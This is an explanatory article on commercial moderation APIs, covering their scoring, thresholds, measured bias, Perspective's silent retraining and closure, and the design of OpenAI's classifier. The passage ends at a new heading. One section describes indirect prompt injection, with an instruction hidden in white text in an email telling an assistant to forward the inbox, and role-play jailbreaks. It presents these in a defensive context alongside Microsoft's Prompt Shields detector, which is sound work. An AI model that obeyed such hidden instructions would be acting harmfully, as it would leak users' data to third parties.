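# Commercial moderation APIs for language models: Perspective API, OpenAI Moderation and Azure AI Content Safety

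## What a moderation API does and how to read its output

A moderation API is a hosted classifier that developers query over the internet to check whether text or an image falls into listed categories of harm. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. The categories and their definitions make up the classifier's taxonomy. Most taxonomies include hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, though companies define them differently. News sites, games companies and social networks run these classifiers on what people post. Developers also use them with language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, where both the user's request and the model's answer may need checking.

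Three of the best-known services were built for different purposes. Google's technology incubator Jigsaw launched Perspective API in February 2017 for the comment sections of news sites, a problem that Google's *When computers learn to swear* described at the time. The service's last day is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. OpenAI opened its moderation endpoint in August 2022 for the traffic of its own language models, and *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) invited developers to check that traffic for free. Microsoft released Azure AI Content Safety in 2023 as a standalone service for its Azure cloud customers. According to Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users*, they could apply it to other companies' models and to their own users' posts.

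### The request cycle

In a homework chatbot for schools, for example, the application sends each pupil's question to the moderation API, which returns a score or a label for each category. The application compares these with limits the developer has chosen. Depending on how the developer has programmed it, it may then pass the question to the language model, block it, warn the pupil, log it, or queue the exchange for a member of staff. The application can also send the model's answer to the API. Checking the question can stop a bad request before the model runs, and checking the answer can catch a harmful reply to a question that looked innocent. Microsoft reports that the energy company Shell does both on its internal AI platform.

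OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to the endpoint, describes a combined request that returns a model's answer together with scores for the question and the answer. The model generates its answer regardless of the scores, so the application has to read them before it displays anything. If the application streams the answer word by word, the scores arrive only after the whole text is available, when the user may have already read it. A moderation step can also fail and return an error instead of scores, so the developer must decide in advance whether the application lets unchecked text through.

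The classifier's output depends only on the text or image in the request. The sender's history, the rest of the conversation and the application's purpose have no effect unless the developer includes them. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "I will kill you", which its taxonomy counts as violence even though the sentence may be unobjectionable in fiction. Developers can send more context, but classification may be less accurate on longer inputs. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial services, notes that OpenAI advised developers to split long texts into pieces of under 2,000 characters for better accuracy, but did not explain what to do when one piece is flagged and the next is not.

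Hartmann and colleagues list several alternatives to blocking a post: age barriers, temporary holds, warning labels and withholding it from recommendations. They also describe a middle course between full automation and full human review, in which the application acts on clear cases and sends those near the threshold to a person. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, warned that its models "make too many errors" for automated moderation. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Content Safety recommends human review, partly so that people whose posts the system wrongly flagged have recourse.

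The developer is therefore responsible for choosing both the limit and the action. OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy. Google went further in the terms of its Natural Language API, another service in the audit, and disclaimed responsibility for how customers interpret the scores. Hartmann and colleagues object that developers lack the information they need for this, since most providers disclose little about where their classifiers fail and only Perspective gave much help with choosing a limit. They leave open whether a company that sells such a service should be liable for systematic errors. Their complaint is fair, but developers still have to find out how the classifier behaves on their own application's content.

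### Harmful content and attacks on a model

Recognising harmful content is a different task from recognising an attempt to manipulate a language model. For example, an assistant reading a user's email might encounter an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The instruction is not hateful, sexual or violent, so scores near zero from a content classifier would be correct, but they would not stop the attack.

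Microsoft offers a separate detector for such cases, Prompt Shields, which detects two kinds of attack. In a user prompt attack, also called a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model ignore its rules. In a document attack, also called indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The user may then be the victim, and a check on what the user typed would find nothing, so the application has to send the document itself to Prompt Shields.

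None of the thirteen categories in OpenAI's endpoint covers attacks on a model. Neither do the attributes in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, where "identity attack" refers to abuse of people. A content classifier could still flag part of an attack. For example, a user might put a request for weapon instructions inside a role-play meant to loosen the model's rules, and the classifier could flag the request while an attack detector flags the role-play. But a low score from a content classifier is not evidence that a text is safe for a model to act on.

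### Scores, thresholds and errors

Perspective and OpenAI return a score from 0 to 1 for each category. The score measures how confident the classifier is that the content fits the category, not how severe the content is. In the OpenAI guide, a single frame from a war film receives 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The 0.86 means that the classifier is fairly sure the frame shows violence; a clear picture of a minor scuffle could score as high. Azure instead rates how harmful the content is, as safe, low, medium or high severity. "Low" on Azure can be a confident finding of mild harm, so a developer who reads it as a low confidence score will misunderstand it.

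A score of 0 can mean that the classifier did not check the content for that category. OpenAI's classifier does not examine images for hate, so an image sent without text scores 0 for hate whatever it shows.

A score of 0.3 can be read as a 30% chance that an item breaks the policy only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 30 of every 100 items with that score do break it. OpenAI announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that the new model's scores represent this probability more accurately than before. A classifier that is calibrated on one mix of content may not be calibrated on another, and an uncalibrated score only ranks items.

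To turn a score or severity level into a decision, the application needs a threshold, the value at which it treats content as flagged. OpenAI supplies a ready-made yes or no for each category (yes for violence in the war film, no for graphic violence), and developers can use that or set thresholds of their own. Any threshold produces two kinds of error, because some harmless items land above it and some harmful ones below. Three rates describe the result:

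- **Recall** is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.
- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

Hartmann and colleagues call flagging legitimate speech over-moderation and missing harmful speech under-moderation. Over-moderation shows up as a high false positive rate, and under-moderation as a high false negative rate, which is the same as low recall. On Civil Comments, a collection of fairly long online comments, Google's Natural Language API flagged 58.4% of the harmless items and missed only 1.8% of the hateful ones. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection in which the hate is mostly implied, Amazon Comprehend flagged 7.2% of the harmless items and missed 51.9% of the hateful ones. But Amazon's classifier flagged 44.2% of the harmless items in HateXplain, a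 collection of short posts. Whether a classifier over-moderates or under-moderates therefore depends on the kind of content and the threshold.

Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision, so one pair of precision and recall figures describes only one threshold. To compare classifiers across all thresholds, researchers often report the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. They start with a threshold so strict that they flag almost nothing, lower it step by step, and plot precision against recall at each step. The area under the curve lies between 0 and 1, and a classifier that ranks every harmful item above every harmless one scores 1.

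What counts as a good AUPRC depends on the share of harmful items in the test set. A classifier that guesses at random flags a random selection of items, so its precision at every threshold is about equal to that share. Its precision-recall curve is therefore roughly flat, and the area under it is about the same as the share of harmful items. An AUPRC of 0.6 is barely better than chance if half the items are harmful, since guessing would score about 0.5, but far better than chance if one item in a hundred is harmful, since guessing would score about 0.01.

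AUPRC figures from different test sets are not directly comparable. Markov and colleagues ran Perspective's identity-attack score on four collections of text labeled for hate, and the AUPRC ranged from 0.60 to 0.88. The classifier was the same each time, but the text, the definition of hate behind the labels and the proportion of hateful items varied, and the effects of these differences can't be separated using the AUPRC alone. Some studies, including the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, instead report ROC AUC, the area under a plot of recall against false positive rate. Random guessing scores 0.5 on any test set, but a classifier with a high ROC AUC can still have poor precision when harm is rare.

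### When the harm is rare

In most applications, harmful content is rare. Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the prompts they sampled from OpenAI's users. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is useless at that rate because a classifier that never flagged self-harm would be right 99.96% of the time.

At that rate, a million prompts contain about 400 cases of self-harm and 999,600 prompts without it. Assume, purely for illustration, a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 360 of the 400 cases. It also flags 1% of the other 999,600 prompts, which is 9,996. Of 10,356 flags in all, 360 are correct, a precision of 3.5%, with about 28 false flags for every real case. In general, if *p* is the share of harmful items,

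precision = (*p* × recall) / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate).

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and recall stays at 90%.

| Harmful share of a million items | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 1% | 360 | 9,996 | 3.5% |
| 0.04% | 0.1% | 360 | about 1,000 | 26.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |

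Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its value still leaves almost three false flags for each correct one. The bottom row shows the same classifier as the top row, with the same recall and false positive rate, but on a test set that is half harmful. A developer who saw only the 98.9% would expect nearly every flag to be correct.

Test sets are often half harmful because a random sample of real traffic would contain too few harmful items to measure anything. Hartmann and colleagues balanced all four of their test sets this way. Amazon Comprehend did best on Civil Comments, with a recall of 91.9% and a false positive rate of 7.5%, giving a precision of about 92%. Markov and colleagues found undesired content of any kind in about 3.4% of a random sample of production traffic. At that share, with the same recall and false positive rate, precision would fall to about 30%. The two rates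 would probably change too, because chatbot prompts do not read like news comments.

How much precision an application needs depends on what happens when a message is flagged. If a self-harm flag only adds a helpline number to the chatbot's reply, 9,996 unnecessary helpline numbers may be acceptable for the sake of 360 useful ones. The same threshold is indefensible if the flag suspends the user's account.

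The threshold therefore has to be chosen using the application's own traffic. Microsoft states that no estimate of Content Safety's accuracy applies to all uses, and it tells customers to evaluate the service on real data before deployment. It suggests starting with 50 texts or images per category, examining the errors, adjusting the threshold and repeating. Fifty items will expose gross mistakes but are too few to settle the kind of question in the table. If a classifier flags none of 50 harmless items, its true false positive rate could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless items without one false flag.

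Precision is easier to measure than recall, since staff can review a sample of what the classifier flagged and count how many flags were correct. Measuring recall requires a search for what it missed. At a rate of 0.04%, a random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain around four cases of self-harm, flagged or not. Developers can look first among items that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be concentrated, but this will not find harmful content that scored near zero. The work continues after launch, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration over time.

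## Perspective API: toxicity scores, bias and closure

Perspective API grew out of research that Jigsaw did with Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. The New York Times, an early user, announced in June 2017 that the tool would let it extend comments to most of its articles by the end of the year, according to the technology news site OODA Loop. The service was free and eventually covered 18 languages, and by 2021 it was processing 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study the API and describes it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity.

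### How raters' labels became a score

Perspective's main output is a toxicity score, which estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic. It also returns scores for severe toxicity, insult, threat, profanity and identity attack. Jigsaw built the classifier using comments that people had already rated. For one early collection, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page, 5,000 crowd workers rated about 160,000 comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. A neural network trained on such ratings learns to predict, from the words alone, how raters would judge a new comment.

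Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out that the instructions for raters required only one of these conditions, so a rater could label a comment toxic for its swearing even if nobody would leave because of it. The researchers also question whether toxicity drives people away, citing evidence that removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduces the time users spend there. The effect depends on the reader as well as the text, since some readers leave and others stay to argue.

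Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless, but few real comment sections have that balance. If 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 in that set are toxic, then on a site where 5% of all comments are toxic, only about 17% of those scoring 0.8 would be. The classifier also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation.

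### From comment sections to language models

Around 2021, Jigsaw's engineers noticed spikes in requests. AI companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, wanted to know how toxic their models' text was. Perspective's lead engineer, Lucy Vasserman, recalled being asked to score millions or billions of pieces of text within a day or a week.

Some developers used the scores to clean training data. Google and DeepMind, for example, reported removing text that Perspective flagged before training their language models. Others used the scores to grade finished models, often with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web released in 2020. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. The dataset's creators used Perspective to select 25,000 sentences from each quarter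 of the toxicity scale, then cut each sentence in two. A researcher gives a language model the first half as a prompt, has it write 25 continuations, and scores them with Perspective. A continuation that scores above 0.5 counts as toxic. The researcher reports the average of each prompt's highest score and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

Stanford's HELM, a benchmark that compares many language models on the same tasks, adopted a smaller version with 1,000 prompts and five continuations each. HELM's main toxicity measure is the share of continuations that Perspective scores as toxic. Of the papers in the 2026 review, 61 used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data. Another 50 used it to study online discussion, and 83 tested it or used it as a comparison classifier.

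Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues object that the same classifier could both filter a model's training data and grade the model. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless sentences in some dialect, a company that filters with it removes those sentences, and its model learns less of the dialect. Perspective then gives the model a lower toxicity score because it uses the dialect less, so the original mistake looks like an improvement. The argument is sound, but it rests on a review of published methods that did not measure the size of the effect in any particular model.

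### Identity terms, dialect and language

Jigsaw researchers Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) reported one such mistake in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. Early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The researchers traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58). The classifier had seen too few harmless uses of the word to learn that the word itself is not toxic.

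To measure the bias, they wrote templates such as "I am a [identity]" and "I hate all [identity]" and filled them with a wide range of identity terms, producing 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Since only the identity term changes within a template, a classifier without this bias should make errors at the same rate for every term.

Their remedy was to add 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. They chose enough passages to bring each term's share of toxic examples into line with the dataset as a whole, and did this separately for short and long texts because toxic comments tend to be short. For comparison, they trained a control version with 4,620 random Wikipedia passages. To measure bias, they added up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The total fell from 74.1 to 52.9 with the chosen passages, which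 left much of the bias in place, and rose slightly to 77.7 with the random ones. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed with the chosen passages, with a ROC AUC of 0.959 against 0.960 before.

These were research classifiers, and the results do not show how the live API scored the same sentences. Jigsaw later released about two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that had closed in 2017. The comments were labeled for toxicity and for mentions of identity, and Jigsaw ran a public competition to reduce the bias. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced measures for detecting the bias in real comments instead of template sentences.

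Dialect can cause false positives even when a text names no group. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African-American English in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, but most of their evidence comes from classifiers they trained themselves on two academic collections of tweets, rather than from Perspective API. One classifier wrongly labeled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, against 9% of those in white-aligned English. The other wrongly labeled 26% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive.

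They offered much less evidence on Perspective itself, showing scores for only two pairs of phrases. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%. A greeting with a reclaimed slur scored 90%, while "What's up, bro!" scored 7%. They added in a footnote that Perspective displays similar racial bias, crediting an article by Anna Chung. Two pairs illustrate the problem but cannot show how often it occurs, so the claim that such tweets are twice as likely to be labeled offensive applies only to the academic classifiers.

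Sap and colleagues also tested a possible source of the bias. They asked crowd workers whether 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, and scored the answers from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). When the instructions drew attention to a tweet's dialect, the average rating for African-American English fell from 0.55 to 0.44. Perspective's raters also judged text without knowing who wrote it, so they may have rated African-American English as more offensive for the same reason. Outsiders cannot check this, because Jigsaw did not document who its raters were.

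Errors also vary by language. The 2026 review cites a test in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A site using one threshold for both languages would have removed the English insult and published the Hindi one.

### The 2025 audit

David Hartmann led both the 2026 review and the 2025 audit of commercial services. Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues used four English datasets to send about five million queries to Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, Google's Natural Language API and Amazon Comprehend. On Civil Comments, Perspective produced fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than the OpenAI and Microsoft services.

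| Service | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% |

The table does not describe what OpenAI and Microsoft offer now. OpenAI replaced the model behind its endpoint in September 2024, after the tests. The audit covered Microsoft's older product, Content Moderator, but not Azure AI Content Safety.

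Perspective's lead may also be partly due to the choice of dataset, since Jigsaw published Civil Comments and may have trained Perspective on similar material. Perspective's ROC AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments, in line with Jigsaw's own figures, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets.

On ToxiGen, where the hate is mostly implied, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless items but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. One sentence in the dataset ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without using a slur, swearword or threat, or naming a group. To find out which words drove the errors, the auditors masked words in misclassified sentences and measured how the scores changed. Perspective's false alarms on ToxiGen depended on words such as "queer" and "black", while words such as "lucky" and "protect" helped hateful sentences escape detection. This resembles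 the problem Dixon and colleagues had found. A classifier that relies on individual words will flag harmless sentences containing words it associates with toxicity and miss hateful sentences that avoid them. The auditors also suspect that training data contains too few examples of implied hate.

The 75.4% still needs some qualification. Jigsaw built Perspective to detect rudeness, and a politely worded racist claim may not be rude. A lower threshold would also have caught more of the hate, and the false positive rate of 1.2% left room to lower it. Perspective's ROC AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, meaning that a randomly chosen hateful item outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time. Some of the dataset's labels are doubtful too. When the auditors read a sample of the items labelled hateful that Perspective had missed in ToxiGen and HateXplain, they judged 11% not hateful and were unsure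 about another 12%.

In the audit's sample of false positives, neutral sentences that mentioned a group made up 6% of Perspective's errors, compared with 15% to 27% for the other four services. This is consistent with Jigsaw's work on identity terms having reduced the problem, although the audit cannot show why the services differed. Some bias remained. When the auditors swapped identity terms within otherwise identical sentences, the terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores on average in every service.

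### Silent retraining

Jigsaw had to retrain Perspective from time to time because slurs change and known biases need correcting. Users could not choose which version to query, and Jigsaw said that it could not announce every update. A news site might notice only a change in how much its moderators had to review, but an unannounced update could change the results of a researcher comparing scores from different years.

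Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by using Perspective to rescore the RealToxicityPrompts collection, which was first scored before September 2020. In the February 2023 rescoring, the number of prompts labeled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues report a net fall of 49%, although these counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The whole change came from the classifier, because the text was identical.

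In April 2023, when the HELM benchmark had been running for only about six months, they rescored the continuations that 37 language models had written for it. HELM had scored each model when it joined and kept that score, so models that joined at different times could have scores from different versions of Perspective. The share of toxic continuations changed for only 13 models, but 24 models moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, where first is least toxic, because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had nearly equal scores, so small changes moved them several places. The least toxic models stayed near the top.

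Outdated prompt labels caused a less obvious problem. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many kept the original 2020 labels while scoring new continuations with the current version of the API. By the newer version's standards, much of the "toxic" group was mild, and mild prompts tend to draw mild continuations. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the models looked more toxic, especially on toxic prompts. Papers that kept the old labels had therefore made their models look safer than they were.

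"On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research" advises researchers to publish the text their models generate, record the date of scoring, and rescore old text before comparing it with new. For benchmarks such as HELM, it suggests sending a fixed set of control sentences to Perspective whenever a new model is added. If the scores for those sentences have changed, the maintainers should rescore every model.

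### Closure

Rescoring will become impossible when Jigsaw shuts Perspective down on 31 December 2026. In its closure notice, Jigsaw cites advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and its own shift to other challenges. It accepted requests for access and higher quotas only until February 2026. It offers no direct help with moving to another service, but says that various available tools were inspired by Perspective.

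To preserve some basis for comparison, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. A researcher who develops a new classifier can run it on the same texts and see where its results differ from Perspective's. The archive contains scores and record identifiers but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets, and some of the social media posts may no longer be available. The scores also reflect Perspective only as it was when the researchers collected them, so nobody can use them to settle disputes about results from earlier versions. Settling those would require Jigsaw to release the models, which the reviewers have asked it to do, along with the rating guidelines.

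They also warn against simply switching to Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative. It covers only seven languages, and its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. However, users can keep a copy of the version they used.

The reviewers conclude that Perspective was never fit for the central role that researchers gave it. Researchers share the blame, since many used the toxicity score to measure things Jigsaw had not designed it for. In one study of political incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's best F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1, was only 0.33. Jigsaw was unusually open. It published training data, model descriptions and evidence of its own classifiers' bias, and critics relied on much of this material. The reviewers acknowledge that, by focusing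 on known faults, they may underrepresent the cases where Perspective worked well. They also caution against concluding that its closed competitors were better, because outsiders have been far less able to examine them.

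## OpenAI's moderation endpoint

OpenAI needed a classifier for the prompts people sent to its language models and the text the models returned, whereas Jigsaw built Perspective to judge readers' comments. These texts were usually much longer than the tweets and Wikipedia comments in public datasets, and many contained examples to show the model what to do. Markov and colleagues found that classifiers trained on public datasets performed poorly on this traffic, so much of their work was on getting better training data. OpenAI has since replaced their classifier but still refers developers to their paper to explain how it collects and labels data.

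### The 2022 classifier

The taxonomy had five broad categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The researchers divided the first three into grades of severity. The most serious grade of hate covered threats and calls for violence against a group, and a lower grade covered derogatory stereotypes. Neutral mentions of a group did not count as undesired, nor did hateful remarks quoted for the sake of commentary. The grades let the classifier distinguish between statements that can have different consequences, such as a call to kill the members of a group and a claim that they are dishonest. Finer definitions also reduced disagreement among the people who labeled the data.

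The classifier was a small GPT model. The researchers replaced its final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with eight small neural networks called heads, each of which scored one category. Five heads covered the broad categories, and the other three covered sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and graphic violence. Using separate heads caused less interference between categories than a single network with eight outputs, and left fewer parameters to train.

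The researchers found few public examples of text about self-harm or graphic violence to start from, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3 write some. To vary the examples, they combined randomly chosen details in each prompt, such as the narrator's age, the type of text and the quality of the writing.

### Finding rare harm in real traffic

Almost all production traffic is harmless, so people who label a random sample spend most of their time on text that does little to improve the classifier. Markov and colleagues used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. They drew a large random sample of production text, masked personal information and scored every item with the classifier. They picked some items at random, some that scored above a threshold, and some that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least sure. The random items kept the training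 data close to ordinary traffic. After people labeled the selection, the researchers retrained the classifier on the enlarged dataset and repeated the process.

To measure the benefit of active learning, the researchers started with 6,000 labeled public examples and ran three rounds of training with active learning and three with random selection. In each round they scored 500,000 production samples and added about 2,000 of them to the training data. About 40% of the samples chosen by active learning contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For threatening hate, the figures were 0.67% and 0.03%. Over three rounds, that is roughly 40 examples compared with two, so the ratio is imprecise, but two examples are too few to learn from. By the end, active learning had produced the better classifier in every category.

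The method relies on the classifier already partly recognising harmful text. If it scores a new kind of hateful text near zero, that text can enter the training data only through the randomly selected share, where it will be rare.

The researchers also checked the labels. Most items were harmless, so labelers and auditors would agree on most of them even if the labelers did poor work. For each category, auditors therefore reviewed ten items that labelers had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. The researchers also split the training data in two, trained a classifier on each half, and used it to score the other half. Where a classifier disagreed with the existing labels, auditors checked a sample, and if more than 30% of the sample was mislabeled, people relabeled all the disputed items.

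### Learning from unlabeled text

At the start of the project, OpenAI had labeled public text and a large supply of production text without labels. Markov and colleagues made use of the unlabeled text through domain adversarial training. In this method, one part of the network, the feature extractor, turns each text into a list of numbers, and the classifier bases its scores on that list. A separate network, the critic, reads the same numbers and returns a single value. The critic learns to make its average value for public text differ as much as possible from its average value for production text:

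gap = | average value on public text − average value on production text |

The feature extractor learns to keep that gap small. The whole system is trying to find the settings of the extractor and classifier that minimise

classification error + λ × (the largest gap the critic can find).

The weight λ, which the researchers set to 0.01, determines how much the gap counts relative to classification error. They also kept the critic's parameters between −0.01 and 0.01, since otherwise it could widen the gap just by scaling up its outputs. If even the best critic finds only a small gap, the classifier represents public and production text similarly, and what it learns about hate from labeled tweets is more likely to apply to prompts. Training the critic requires only the source of each text, so production text can be used without labels.

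The researchers tested the method on production text. With about 90,000 public training examples, it raised the AUPRC for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281. After they added 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labeled production examples, it raised the AUPRC only from 0.621 to 0.632, because the classifier could now learn from production text directly. The method still improved detection of graphic violence (0.443 to 0.533), but it made hate detection worse (0.843 to 0.818). The researchers suspect that the network could not find one representation that worked very well for both kinds of text.

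Labeled production data helped far more than the adversarial method. Without that method, the synthetic examples raised the self-harm figure only to 0.086, so nearly all of the rise to 0.621 came from the 60,000 production examples. Few outsiders could repeat this, because they don't have access to OpenAI's traffic.

### The comparison with Perspective

Markov and colleagues also compared their classifier with Perspective. On OpenAI's own test set, their classifier had an AUPRC of 0.797 for hate, against 0.691 for Perspective. On Jigsaw's collection of toxic comments, Perspective scored higher, with 0.977 against 0.930. The Jigsaw comparison is rough because OpenAI's taxonomy has no category for toxicity, so the researchers used an approximate match.

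Each system therefore did best on data labeled according to its own taxonomy, except that OpenAI's classifier scored slightly higher than Perspective on identity-based hate in Jigsaw's data (0.689 to 0.664). OpenAI's classifier had been trained on half of Jigsaw's training data, which may have helped. It also scored higher on two outside hate speech datasets, one of tweets (0.647 to 0.596) and one of posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront (0.905 to 0.875). The main lesson for developers is to check whether a service's definitions match their application's rules before comparing scores.

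### The current model

OpenAI released the current model, omni-moderation, in September 2024. It is based on GPT-4o and accepts text and images but not audio. The endpoint is free within rate limits and covers thirteen categories. Two of them, "illicit" and "illicit/violent", were new in 2024 and cover advice on committing wrongdoing, such as shoplifting. The writing assistant Grammarly uses the endpoint to check its output, as does the audio company ElevenLabs, which also uses its own tools.

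OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the AUPRC on text for each category. The last column shows Markov and colleagues' results for the 2022 classifier, where a matching category existed.

| Category | Accepts images | AUPRC, current model | AUPRC, 2022 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Yes | 0.950 | 0.970 |
| Violence | Yes | 0.875 | 0.737 |
| Sexual/minors | No | 0.872 | 0.764 |
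| Self-harm | Yes | 0.841 | 0.807 |
| Harassment | No | 0.832 | 0.619 |
| Self-harm/intent | Yes | 0.826 | – |
| Violence/graphic | Yes | 0.822 | 0.606 |
| Hate | No | 0.790 | 0.797 |
| Illicit | No | 0.747 | – |
| Illicit/violent | No | 0.725 | – |
| Hate/threatening | No | 0.711 | 0.727 |
| Self-harm/instructions | Yes | 0.673 | – |
| Harassment/threatening | No | 0.637 | – |

Both documents refer to the same public dataset. If OpenAI has not changed the data or labels since 2022, the newer model is much better at recognising harassment and graphic violence, but no better at recognising hate. The low figure for threatening harassment does not prove that the model is worst at that category, because rare categories tend to have lower AUPRCs and the document does not give the share of harmful items in each category. The results are OpenAI's own, from September 2024, and do not cover later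 datasets or show how well the model judges images.

OpenAI reports the largest gains in multilingual performance. Only about 5% of the 2022 classifier's training examples were in languages other than English. In OpenAI's internal test of 40 languages, omni-moderation beat the model it replaced in 98% of them. In Telugu, the score rose to 6.4 times its former value. If that score is an AUPRC, which cannot exceed 1, the older model must have scored below 0.16, so the multiple partly reflects how poor the older model was. The new model also does better in Spanish, Chinese and seven other languages than the old one did in English, which is more informative than the Telugu multiple.

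### Reading a response

In the war-film example, OpenAI flags the frame for violence but not for graphic violence. Any flagged category also sets the overall flag, so an application that reads only the overall flag would treat this frame the same way as a death threat. A history-teaching site could instead ignore the violence flag and act only on graphic violence.

The response also lists, for each category, whether the classifier used the text, the image or both. For the war film, this list is empty for hate, harassment and the other text-only categories. OpenAI states that these categories return 0 for an image without text, but in its example some have tiny scores, such as 0.002 for threatening harassment. An application should therefore use the list, not scores of 0, to determine what the classifier checked.

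The most serious gap is in detecting images of child sexual abuse, because the category for sexual content involving minors accepts only text. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* warns that the endpoint is no substitute for dedicated detection of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected images to omni-moderation. In November 2026, OpenAI released a separate image classifier, free to approved organisations, which its *Changelog* (2026) describes as a way to prioritise images for human review. The classifier returns separate signals for possible CSAM and possible AI-generated CSAM.

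OpenAI notes that its moderation endpoint can flag a chatbot's refusal if the refusal discusses the harmful subject. An application that hides every flagged answer might therefore hide a reply that declined to discuss suicide methods and offered a helpline.

### Scores that do not stop anything

By June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI had added the combined request, which returns scores with a generated reply but doesn't block it. In *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer objected that this could create false confidence. The language model still processes an abusive prompt, the developer argued, and OpenAI could still ban the developer's account because of it. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI's staff confirmed the limit and recommended using the standalone endpoint to screen prompts before sending them to the model. Another developer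 defended the feature because it saves a separate request when one model's output becomes the next model's input.

The objection is right about prompts from untrusted users, but the combined request is still useful for checking answers. The combined request also leaves some text unchecked in applications whose model can use outside tools, such as a search engine. OpenAI scores what the model sends to a tool and what the tool returns when these appear in the conversation, but not the tool's name or description.

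A lawsuit over ChatGPT alleges that OpenAI did not act on its own systems' self-harm scores. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with scores above 50% and 23 above 90%, but never stopped a conversation. It also alleges that a photograph he uploaded shortly before his death scored 0% for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility. It said in a court filing that November that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. If the alleged figures are correct, the classifier missed the photograph but flagged the messages, which raises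 the question of what OpenAI did with those scores.

### Bias between groups

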